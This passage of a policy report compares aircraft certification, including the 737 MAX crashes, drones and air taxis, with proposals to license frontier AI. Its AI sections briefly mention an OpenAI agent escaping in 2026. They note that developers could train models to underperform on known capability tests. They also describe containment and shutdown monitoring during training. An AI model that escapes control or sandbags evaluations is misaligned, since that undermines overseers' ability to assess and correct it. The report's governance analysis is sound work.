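The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967. In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to Airbus, which had just announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a replacement, and applied for an amended certificate.

Regulation was only one reason Boeing updated the 737 instead of designing a new airliner. A new design would have cost billions of dollars more in engineering and factory tools and arrived years later, and Airbus was also updating an old design. But the old certificate was valuable. Boeing told the FAA that bringing the cockpit's warning system up to the current standard would cost more than $10 billion, and the FAA granted an exception. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million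 per aircraft if regulators required it.

The new engines were larger and sat farther forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep maneuvers. To make the MAX handle like earlier 737s, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It acted on one sensor's reading, although the aircraft had two sensors.

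Boeing judged that a false activation of MCAS would not be catastrophic in normal flight, because it assumed pilots would recognize the problem and respond within seconds. Investigators for the House transportation committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. In 2016 Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The software could also activate repeatedly. Boeing did not mention MCAS in the pilots' manual, and the FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 without requiring simulator training.

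On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft hit the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying, although its own analysis estimated about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way on March 10, 2019, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States did so two days after that. The fleet had flown on the order of a million hours, so MCAS had caused fatal crashes at more than a thousand times the rate the rules allow for catastrophic failures.

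The investigations agreed that the FAA had not understood MCAS. The FAA had originally delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. A panel of experts from ten aviation authorities found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who did the delegated work. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents reported such pressure.

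Delegation does not explain everything the FAA missed. Boeing might have misled the agency even if FAA staff had done every assessment themselves. The inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal fraud charge.

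In January 2020, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended the system, concluding that certifying the MAX as a completely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. This is plausible for the review of MCAS, since even under a new certificate, engineers could have made the same wrong assumption about pilots. But Boeing had promised a familiar aircraft, which gave it a reason to play down MCAS, and a new design might not have needed the software.

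### Certification times after the reform

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any software that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA now approves the individual employees who make findings on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. The Act also limits the FAA from delegating the review of new or unusual features until it has reviewed the safety assumptions behind them.

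In 2019 the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft and began issuing them all itself. It did not start sharing the task with Boeing again until September 2025.

The table shows the time from first flight to certification for several jets. The Airbus figure is for European approval, and the others are for FAA approval.

| Aircraft | First flight | Certification | Months |
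|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777 | June 1994 | April 1995 | 10 |
| Boeing 787-8 | December 2009 | August 2011 | 20 |
| Boeing 737 MAX 8 | January 2016 | March 2017 | 13 |
| Gulfstream G600 | December 2016 | June 2019 | 30 |
| Gulfstream G700 | February 2020 | March 2024 | 49 |
| Airbus A321XLR | June 2022 | July 2024 | 25 |
| Boeing 737 MAX 7 | March 2018 | August 2026 | 101 |
| Boeing 737 MAX 10 | June 2021 | October 2026 | 64 |
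| Boeing 777-9 | January 2020 | Not yet | More than 82 |

Stricter certification caused only part of this slowdown. Vasile (2026), in *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*, attributes that aircraft's delay to the two crashes, the overhaul of certification and a problem with the engine's anti-ice system. That problem was a real hazard, because the system could overheat and damage the engine's casing. Boeing also had to deal with the pandemic and the panel that blew off a MAX 9 in flight in January 2024. The two Gulfstream business jets are a very small sample, but they are better evidence of a general effect because their maker had nothing to do with the MAX. The G700 took 19 months longer than the G600, and Gulfstream attributed much of its wait to more detailed FAA scrutiny, especially of software.

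The 777X, a larger version of the 777 with new engines and wings, shows how hard it is to separate the regulator's delays from the company's. Boeing launched it in 2013 and planned the first delivery for 2020. Engine trouble delayed the first flight until January 2020. In May 2021 the FAA told Boeing that the aircraft was not ready for the flight tests that count toward certification, and those tests began only in July 2024. A month later Boeing stopped test flights because a part that connects the engine to the wing had failed. In October 2025 the company postponed the first delivery to 2027 and recorded a $4.9 billion charge.

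Since then, an engine seal has proved less durable than the engine's maker, GE Aerospace, expected. KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X* reported in September 2026 that GE had redesigned the seal and was waiting for the FAA to certify it, while Boeing could keep using the old one in its certification work. According to Xinhua's *Boeing narrows Q3 net loss as revenue rises 4 pct* (2026), Boeing said in late October that the first delivery was still on track for 2027. Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* forecasts another delay in certification. Even if Boeing meets its target, the aircraft will be seven years late, and much of that delay is due to faults that passengers would have wanted fixed before the FAA certified it.

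### Why small aircraft stopped changing

American manufacturers shipped 17,811 small and business aircraft in 1978 and only 928 in 1994, a fall of about 95%. Many of the models they sold were already old. Cessna still makes the 172, a four-seat airplane first certified in 1955.

Certification costs are a bigger burden for small aircraft because a company spreads them over a few hundred sales at much lower prices. They probably explain why so few companies offered new designs, but they cannot explain the collapse in sales, because the same basic rules were in force during the 1970s boom.

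Manufacturers blamed product liability. The industry's annual cost of claims rose from about $24 million in the late 1970s to more than $200 million in the mid-1980s, and a company could face a lawsuit over an airplane it had built decades earlier. Cessna stopped making piston airplanes in 1986. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over aircraft and parts more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed production, and industry shipments reached about 2,800 in 2000.

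That recovery suggests liability had done real damage, but shipments were still less than a sixth of their 1978 level. High fuel prices and interest rates had also hurt demand, and the government had cut its support for veterans' flight training. Buyers could choose from a huge stock of durable used airplanes, which made new ones harder to sell, just as good existing drugs make it harder to sell new drugs.

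A 2004 rule on light-sport aircraft provides more direct evidence about certification, because it let manufacturers of very light two-seat airplanes declare that a design met an industry standard instead of getting a type certificate. Companies brought out more than 100 models in about a decade, but most sold in small numbers. Cessna built fewer than 300 of its model, the Skycatcher. The lighter approval process produced many more designs but did not bring customers back.

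In 2017 the FAA replaced many of its detailed rules for small airplanes with broader safety objectives, which companies can meet by following industry standards. Worldwide shipments of piston airplanes rose from 1,085 that year to 1,772 in 2024. Older designs such as the Cessna 172 and the Cirrus SR22 accounted for much of this growth, so the new rules can't have contributed much to it.

The FAA went further in July 2025 with a rule called MOSAIC (Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification), which extended the light-sport approach to heavier and faster aircraft with up to four seats. The rule replaced the 1,320-pound weight limit with a limit based mainly on how slowly the aircraft can fly. The provisions for manufacturers took effect in July 2026, too recently to have changed sales much.

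### Drones and the wait for a rule

In 2012 Congress told the FAA to integrate drones into the national airspace by September 2015. The agency has integrated them in phases, as its *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes. But FAA rules assumed that an aircraft had a pilot on board, and a few made little sense for a camera drone, such as the requirement to carry certain documents in the cockpit.

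Before its small-drone rule took effect in August 2016, the FAA had to exempt companies one at a time to let them fly drones. It granted the first exemptions for filming to six movie companies in September 2014, and had granted more than 5,000 exemptions by the time the rule took effect. Even with an exemption, the operator usually needed a pilot's license for crewed aircraft, including to photograph a roof with a four-pound drone.

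The 2016 rule, known as Part 107, removed most of this work. A commercial operator who passes a written test can now fly a drone of less than 55 pounds below 400 feet, as long as somebody can see it. The drone needs no type certificate. More than 400,000 people have since qualified as remote pilots. Drone technology did not change enough in August 2016 to explain the difference, so the case-by-case system must have kept out many small businesses.

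Companies that want to use larger drones or fly over longer distances have had a harder time. The FAA certified two drone models in 2013, but only for restricted uses such as surveying in the Arctic. In September 2022 it gave Matternet's M2 the first type certificate for a delivery drone, after a process that took almost four years. Zipline, a California company, had started delivering blood by drone in Rwanda in 2016, six years before the FAA certified it as an air carrier.

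Flights beyond the operator's sight still depend on individual permissions and trials. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the latest trial program started in 2026, after an earlier one ended in 2025. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, on August 7, 2025, almost a year late, and that the White House has been reviewing the final version since July 10, 2026. The legal deadline is December 7, 2026.

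Under the proposal, manufacturers would declare that their drones met accepted standards instead of obtaining type certificates. The hardest question is how drones will avoid other aircraft. In some places, airplanes and helicopters that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. The FAA reopened public comment on this point in January, and Ryan notes that the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions. A mistake could kill people in other aircraft, so the wait may have been partly justified. But fourteen years after Congress asked for drones to be integrated into the airspace, the United States still has no general rule for the flights that make delivery drones useful.

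### Air taxis in America and China

Joby Aviation and Archer Aviation are developing electric aircraft that take off vertically and then fly on wings. Joby began the certification process in 2018. It first expected its aircraft to qualify as a small airplane with special conditions, but in 2022 the FAA decided to treat these aircraft as a separate class called powered lift. The FAA published Joby's final certification criteria only in March 2024 and Archer's in May. It issued a rule on training pilots that October.

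Joby and Archer both originally planned to start service in 2024. Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End* later reported a target of late 2026. *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in November both companies moved their first American passenger flights to 2027. Neither has a type certificate. Joby expects FAA pilot training and more company tests in the first half of 2027, before FAA pilots evaluate the aircraft for certification. Archer can fly demonstrations from a runway in Los Angeles, but its Midnight aircraft has not yet completed a piloted transition from vertical to winged flight. Because this is a basic engineering milestone, the FAA is not the only cause of Archer's delay.

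The Chinese company EHang got its aircraft certified much faster. China's regulator accepted its application for the EH216-S, a two-seat air taxi with no pilot, in January 2021 and issued the type certificate 33 months later, in October 2023. EHang then won approvals for production, for individual aircraft and, in 2025, for operation. By September 2026 it had made more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei, according to *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (Yan, 2026).

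Yet EHang still cannot sell tickets to the Chinese public. Wu (2026), in the Chinese newspaper report *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, explains that regulators became more cautious about the whole industry after a piloted light-sport aircraft had a serious accident in late June. EHang's final approval in Hefei was delayed, even though its own aircraft had made nearly 100,000 flights without a serious accident. It delivered 35 EH216-series aircraft in the second quarter of 2026, down from 52 a year earlier, and withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

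China therefore does lead, but by less than the certificates suggest. The comparison also favors EHang, whose aircraft makes short flights with two people, while Joby's carries a pilot and four passengers much farther and faster. Still, because the FAA changed course in 2022 and issued its criteria late, American companies spent years designing aircraft without knowing exactly what they would have to prove.

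### The ban on overland supersonic flight

In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land because of sonic booms. Companies could get permission for test flights, but the ban, unlike a licensing requirement, gave airlines no way to win approval for regular service by showing that their aircraft were quiet. Manufacturers therefore had little commercial reason to develop quieter supersonic airliners.

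Supersonic airliners faced other obstacles besides the ban. Congress had already stopped funding Boeing's in 1971. The British-French Concorde burned so much fuel that it struggled even on ocean routes. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003.

President Trump's executive order of June 6, 2025 directed the FAA to repeal the ban on civil supersonic flight over land within 180 days and to adopt a noise standard for supersonic aircraft within two years. The ban is a regulation, so repealing it requires FAA rulemaking. A noise standard would replace the ban with something closer to a license, because a company with a quiet enough design could win approval, though it would still need a type certificate.

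### What the safety record gained

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that the worldwide risk of death per airline passenger boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk halved roughly every nine years. From February 2009 until January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airline killed more than one person. Then a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The collision had more to do with helicopter routes and air traffic control than with the jet's design.

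Certification was only part of the reason flying became safer. Jet engines became more reliable, simulators improved pilot training, and new instruments warned crews about terrain and other aircraft. But certification helped spread these gains. After investigators traced a crash to its causes, the FAA could order changes to existing aircraft and update the rules for new ones. Airlines and manufacturers also had strong reasons to avoid crashes, which frighten customers away.

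Small aircraft have a much worse safety record, with about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours of flight. Most of these accidents involve pilot error, and private pilots have less training and backup than airline crews. But their airplanes are also often more than 40 years old, partly because certification made new designs and better instruments expensive. Stricter rules for new aircraft may therefore have caused some deaths by keeping old ones in use.

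## How far do these three histories carry over to AI?

The histories of nuclear power, drugs and aircraft are a better guide to what causes delay than to how long AI developers would wait. In all three industries, companies usually lost more time producing evidence, redoing work and fixing their own problems than waiting for an agency to decide. AI developers might instead lose more time waiting, because they replace their models within months. A year-long review is a small part of a drug's development, but it could outlast a model's time at the frontier.

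### Where the time went

| | Agency's review | Producing evidence | Requirements that changed midway | Causes outside regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Almost four of fifteen years at Vogtle; 14 to 22 months for recent construction permits | Substantial, but hard to separate from ordinary engineering | Probably the largest regulatory cause of delay in the 1970s and 1980s | Weak demand, high interest rates, poor management |
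| Drugs | About a year | Most of the 10 to 15 years of development, though companies would run some trials anyway | Little evidence of a large effect | Competition from good old drugs, poor laboratory models |
| Aircraft | Hard to separate from testing; the two together took 10 to 20 months for Boeing's jets before 2019 | Included in the previous figure | Closer scrutiny after the 737 MAX crashes; late criteria for air taxis | Faults in engines and other parts, product liability, weak demand |

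Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, take the drug industry as their model and conclude that the main cost of approval regulation comes from the experiments a company runs beforehand, not from the agency's decision. This conclusion fits nuclear power less well, since the worst regulatory costs there came from altering half-built plants to meet new rules.

AI developers can still produce evidence fairly quickly because they can test thousands of copies of a model at once, whereas a drug company has to wait for patients to get better or worse. A phase 3 drug trial can take one to four years, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of whether the FDA's methods would suit AI. If a regulator demanded similarly slow evidence for AI, such as a year of limited release to see how a model affects its users, gathering that evidence would cause most of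 the delay, as it does for drugs. Without such a requirement, the agency's own speed would matter much more for AI than it has for drugs.

An agency could save time by approving a model quickly and requiring more tests afterward, but the FDA's experience with this is discouraging. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research five years later. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) found that the FDA has much less power over a company once its product is on the market.

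Changing requirements would probably disrupt the development of a model less than the construction of a reactor. An agency could freeze the rules for the few months of a training run with little loss of safety, much as the FAA freezes them for five years for an airliner. But if a new rule applied to models that had already finished training, a developer might have to retrain one, which would be like rerouting the cables in a half-built plant.

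### How AI differs from the three industries

| | Nuclear plants | Drugs | Aircraft | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the product changes | Rarely | The molecule stays fixed | A new version every several years, with small changes in between | New models every few months, with updates in between |
| Number of companies | Dozens of utilities, few reactor designers | Many, but few for any one disease | Few makers of airliners, more makers of small aircraft | About five leading developers |
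| Harm before sale or operation | Little before the owner loads fuel | Mostly to trial participants | Mostly to test crews | Possible harm to outsiders through theft, escape or internal use |
| Accepted safety tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, but weaker for new technology | Few |
| Foreign rivals | Same rules for plants in the United States | Same rules for sales in the United States | Same rules for sales to American airlines | Same rules possible for sales, but people can download published weights from abroad |

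Licensing's effect on the pace of AI depends most on how often models change. A drug remains the same molecule, so the FDA can pool results from thousands of patients and learn more about it each year. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this is harder with AI, because further training or new software tools can alter a model's risks, and test results for one version may not apply to the next. If every new version needed a full review, developers would spend much of the year waiting.

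The FDA has partly solved this problem for medical software. A company can submit a plan for later changes along with its application, and it doesn't need another approval for changes within the plan. A new use still requires a new approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants AI developers to disclose planned and foreseeable modifications in a similar way. This would work well for routine corrections but badly for training meant to make a model much more capable, because the developer can't say in advance what the model will be able to do.

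The FDA also reviews some devices faster if they resemble ones already on the market. The institute describes how successive generations can drift away from the device the agency originally approved, a problem called predicate creep. Boeing's long series of 737s carried a similar risk. An AI model updated several times a year could drift equally far in a few months.

The small number of frontier developers should make licensing faster. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with few companies, although they say nobody has proved this. A regulator can get to know five companies well, and each has a strong reason to cooperate if it expects to need approval for its next model. Drug companies have the same incentive, since they earn most of their profits from new products. The advantage of having few developers could disappear if better algorithms made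 frontier training affordable for many more companies.

The agency would need enough staff even if few companies applied. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners as of May 2022. AI licensing would need far fewer, but an agency with a few dozen experts could easily become the main source of delay if several companies applied at once.

The risk of harm before a product is sold is a stronger reason to regulate early in AI than in the other industries. Most drugs that fail in development are left unused and harm nobody, but an unreleased AI model could be stolen, or it could escape, as one of OpenAI's agents did in 2026. Requiring approval before sale may therefore be too late, but requiring it before training or internal use would delay research more directly.

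Engineers and doctors also had decades to develop the tests that the three older agencies rely on. FDA reviewers know how drugs damage the liver and how to measure the damage, while AI evaluators have no comparable record of catastrophic failures. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined whether the government could carry out four common proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They expect that creating a licensing agency and settling its standards would take months, if not years. They also warn that licensing could impede useful safety research by smaller groups, though they find that many of licensing's problems apply to the other three proposals too.

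Carpenter and Ezell therefore favor learning from lighter rules first, such as reporting requirements. Federal drug regulation began this way, with the government able to remove dangerous drugs from the market from 1906 but not reviewing new ones before sale until 1938. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harm from AI might happen before the regulator had learned enough, and might be very hard to undo.

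Foreign competition is also harder to control. Any company that sells drugs in the United States has to satisfy the FDA, wherever it is based. An AI law could treat foreign companies that sell model access to Americans the same way, but it could not easily stop Americans from downloading a Chinese model's weights. Carpenter and Ezell expect that looser rules abroad might also attract laboratories and data centers. As a hopeful precedent, they cite European drug regulators, who once demanded less evidence than the FDA and later raised their standards instead of forcing American ones down. But European drug companies already had to meet FDA standards to sell to Americans, while a developer that gives its weights away has much less reason to comply.

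### Approving models or approving their uses

The two institutes studied the same agency but disagreed about where its methods would work best. AI Now thinks FDA-style approval suits particular applications, such as software for screening job applicants, because a regulator can check whether the product does its job. It thinks this kind of review suits general-purpose models poorly, because nobody can list all their uses and harms in advance. It suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system, and takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency.

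The FDA's record supports AI Now's view of applications, because it shows that approval can work for AI with a narrow purpose. According to *Certified Safe*, the agency had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024.

The Ada Lovelace Institute nevertheless recommends a gate for general-purpose models themselves and another for high-risk uses. It interviewed 20 experts and compared AI mainly with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices, which includes some software. Its main argument is that a gate should come after a regulator can identify a danger but before the danger spreads beyond control. A single flaw in a widely used model can affect thousands of products, so the institute would place the gate before the model reaches the companies that build those products.

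The Ada Lovelace Institute has the better argument on catastrophic risks, because someone who wants help making a biological weapon will not apply for approval of that use. AI Now's objection is still a good reason to keep the review of a model narrow. An agency could test for a few specific dangers without trying to show that the model is safe for every use.

A licensing review would be much slower if it covered benefits as well as dangers. AI Now wants developers to prove that their systems work, as drug companies must, partly because a regulator cannot weigh risks against benefits that nobody has measured. But makers of general-purpose models seldom make claims specific enough to test. A license that covered only safety would be closer to the drug law before 1962, when companies introduced far more new drugs than they did afterward. Critics who use the FDA's later record to predict the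 effect of a safety-only license probably exaggerate the delay.

### How far AI advances during a review

How much a delay matters depends partly on how fast AI is improving. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed one measure, the time horizon. METR, the nonprofit AI evaluator where the measure was developed, times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

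Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If that continues, the time horizon at the frontier grows during a review of t months by a factor of

2^(t/3.6).

The table also shows the growth with a doubling time of seven months, which METR (2026) reported for the period from 2019 to 2025.

| Length of review | Where the length comes from | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
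|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | The executive order of June 2026 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 90 days | The unsigned draft of that order | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months | A standard FDA review of a new drug | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | The NRC's limit for a new reactor | 32 times | 5.9 times |

Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, applied to release such a model and waited 18 months. By then frontier models would have time horizons of 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Nobody would pay much for Alder's model if better ones were available. But if every company had to wait equally long, Alder's model might still be among the best on sale, and its main worry would be foreign models that hadn't gone through the review.

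These figures depend on a measure that favors tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The human times are least certain for the longest tasks. In January, METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

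Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader objection using data from inside AI companies. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from METR's measure are 33 times as long as those models can handle at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If these ratios were constant, they would not affect the table, which depends only on growth. But Naam also finds that the time horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR-based estimates implied. If progress on real work matches OpenAI's data, a long review would set developers back much less than the 3.6-month column suggests.

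Alder can also train its next model while the agency reviews the last one, which the calculation leaves out. If every review takes 90 days, the public always gets models 90 days late, but the models improve as fast as before. The delay would grow only if reviews got longer, or if lost sales left Alder with less money for training.

Alder can also use the model for its own research while its release is delayed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much this kind of use speeds up a leading developer. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. The plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times,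 and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the estimate is even roughly right, delaying a release would keep a useful research tool from the public while its developer continued to use it.

A review would slow development itself if the next training run could not start until the review ended. Suppose Alder normally produces a new model every six months, and each model improves on the last by the same factor. A 90-day wait in every cycle would lengthen the cycle to nine months and raise the doubling time from 3.6 to 5.4 months. An 18-month wait would raise the doubling time to 14.4 months. The MONITOR Act would not require this wait, because it covers only release.

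## Which license conditions would change what developers train?

License conditions would change training most if they applied before a developer trains a model or uses it internally. Conditions on release matter less as developers gain more from using their own models for research. Duties to report or register would change very little. The best evidence so far that conditions on training can work is that OpenAI delayed some of its training in the summer of 2026 under safety requirements it had set itself. However, a company can relax requirements that it sets for itself.

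### A test for license conditions

A license condition is binding if it makes a developer train something different, later or not at all, compared with what it would have done without the condition. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, chooses its training compute C to maximize

U(C) + D(C)(1 − p(C))V(C) − k(C) − F

Here U is the value of using the model inside the company and V is the value of releasing it immediately. D is the share of V that remains after any delay, and p is the chance that the agency blocks the release. The training run costs k, and F is the fixed cost of compliance, such as fees for lawyers and auditors.

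F is the same for every size of run Alder could choose, so it doesn't affect which size is best unless it drives Alder out of the business. A condition can change the best size only by changing D, p, k or U.

Alder will keep adding compute until a little more of it costs as much as it brings in:

U′ + D(1 − p)V′ + [D′(1 − p) − Dp′]V = k′

Each prime marks the effect of using slightly more compute. The term in brackets is negative if approval takes longer for larger models or if the agency refuses them more often. Alder then has a reason to train a smaller model, even if refusals are rare.

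### Why a release gate weakens as internal use grows

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Alder's planned run of 3 × 10^26 operations costs $1 billion, and the cost is proportional to compute. The planned model is worth $2 billion, divided between internal use and release, and quadrupling the compute doubles the model's value. Without regulation, the planned size is therefore the most profitable.

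Now the government adds a release gate. The delay costs Alder 20% of the value of release (D = 0.8), and the agency refuses one model in four (p = 0.25), so Alder can expect to keep 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, of that value. If s is the share of the model's value that comes from internal use, the best run shrinks to this fraction of the planned one:

(s + 0.6(1 − s))²

| Share of value from internal use | Best run under a release gate | Reduction |
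|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 × 10^26 | 64% |
| 20% | 1.4 × 10^26 | 54% |
| 50% | 1.9 × 10^26 | 36% |
| 80% | 2.5 × 10^26 | 15% |

A release gate thus loses most of its effect on training when a developer values a model mainly for internal research and programming. If the gate also covered internal use, the training run would shrink by 64% in every row of the table.

Real reductions would probably be much smaller. A refusal rate of one in four is high, and a developer that trained a much smaller model might lose most of its customers, because a model's value depends on how it compares with rival models.

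Alder could also avoid the gate by staying just under a threshold of 10^26 operations. In this example, the smaller run would earn about $820 million. If internal use provides 20% of the value, the best licensed run would earn only about $460 million before compliance costs, so Alder would stay under the threshold. If internal use provides 80%, the licensed run would earn about $850 million before those costs, and Alder would stay under the threshold only if compliance cost more than $25 million. Fixed costs can therefore affect which run a developer chooses near a threshold. Beechcraft made a similar choice when it kept its King Air 200 at exactly 12,500 pounds.

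A threshold defined by the state of the art is harder to evade. A draft bill from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, put a system in its high-concern tier if its capabilities were at or very near the frontier. But Alder might not know its system's tier before training, because the tier would depend partly on what its rivals had built.

The formula leaves out another way Alder can lower the chance of refusal, which is to make the model safer instead of smaller. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company, in preparing a model with very strong hacking abilities for release, trained it to turn down harmful requests more reliably. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra turned down 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that a release gate would change post-training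 before it changed the size of the largest runs.

### Reports, published frameworks and registration

A developer can usually meet a reporting duty without changing the model it planned to train. OpenAI, for example, published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. It draws on OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework, which the company says exceeds current legal requirements in places. Where a law requires less than a company already does, the company has no reason to train differently because of it.

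The House discussion draft of June 2026 went slightly further and would have required large developers to both write risk plans and implement them before releasing new models, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). But developers could still avoid difficult commitments because they would write the plans themselves.

Reports sometimes change behavior. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to disclose how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. Reported releases of the chemicals first listed fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, partly because companies changed how they estimated releases. Neighbors and journalists could easily compare factories by the pounds they released. They would find it much harder to compare two developers' summaries of risk assessments, so AI reports would probably put less pressure on companies.

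Registration has even less direct effect on training. Drug factories must register with the FDA every year, but registering doesn't mean the agency has approved anything they make. An agency would use a register of AI developers mainly to know whom to inspect. Alder would have little reason to avoid registering unless registration brought more serious duties, in which case it might train through a foreign affiliate.

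### Security before training starts

A license could require Alder to protect its weights and isolate its training systems before a run begins. The NRC similarly requires applicants for a reactor operating license to submit a physical security plan. Most of the cost would be fixed, because a secure data center can host a large run as easily as a small one. The condition would therefore affect the date of Alder's run more than its size.

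Security requirements could also make each operation more expensive, for example if Alder could no longer spread a run across several sites. In the illustrative model, raising the cost per operation by 25% shrinks the best run by 36%, however much Alder values internal use.

OpenAI already does much of what such a condition might demand. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the company trains models in an environment without internet access and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and it encrypts its checkpoints, the saved copies of a partly trained model.

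OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. OpenAI would have to change little if governments adopted its current practices as the standard. A license condition changes what a company does only if the company would otherwise do less, so a standard that every large developer already meets would not delay them.

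The easiest way for Alder to evade a security condition is to call a training run an experiment and do it on less secure machines. Alder could also move the run abroad. Inspecting every large computing cluster Alder uses, not just the one named in its application, would address the mislabeled runs but not those in foreign data centers.

### Capability tests with a stopping rule

Under a stopping rule, Alder would test its model during training and stop if the model showed a specified dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Alder could resume training only after putting agreed safeguards in place. Similarly, in drug trials, an independent board reviews interim results and can recommend stopping a trial that seems to be hurting patients, and the FDA can impose a clinical hold.

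Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model under development reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, so only the Critical rule can delay training.

Obeying a stopping rule would cost less than obeying an order to stop building a reactor, because Alder could use the same chips for other work during the pause. Alder would still lose time on its most important model, so it might try to avoid a pause by leaving the most dangerous biology papers out of the training data, which is the kind of change a regulator would want.

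Alder might also respond in less useful ways. It could test rarely, make little effort to bring out the model's full abilities, or train the model to do badly on the known tests. It could stop training just short of the limit, then improve the model's performance by giving it better tools or more time to work on each question.

The rule also requires an agency that is willing to block models. Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. Hashim argues that this would make blocking one legally harder than it is today. If developers see almost no chance of refusal, even an excellent test will have little effect on their plans.

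### Safety cases before training or internal use

The best-known precedent for safety cases comes from the North Sea. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required the operator of each offshore installation to write a safety case and have the regulator accept it before the installation could operate. The operator had to explain how a disaster might happen and why its precautions would prevent one, so completing an equipment checklist was not enough.

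Similarly, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

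A regulator that demanded the standard of proof used for reactors might have to refuse every frontier model, while one that accepted whatever companies can write today might approve all of them. For the condition to block some models and allow others, the agency would have to choose a standard somewhere between these extremes.

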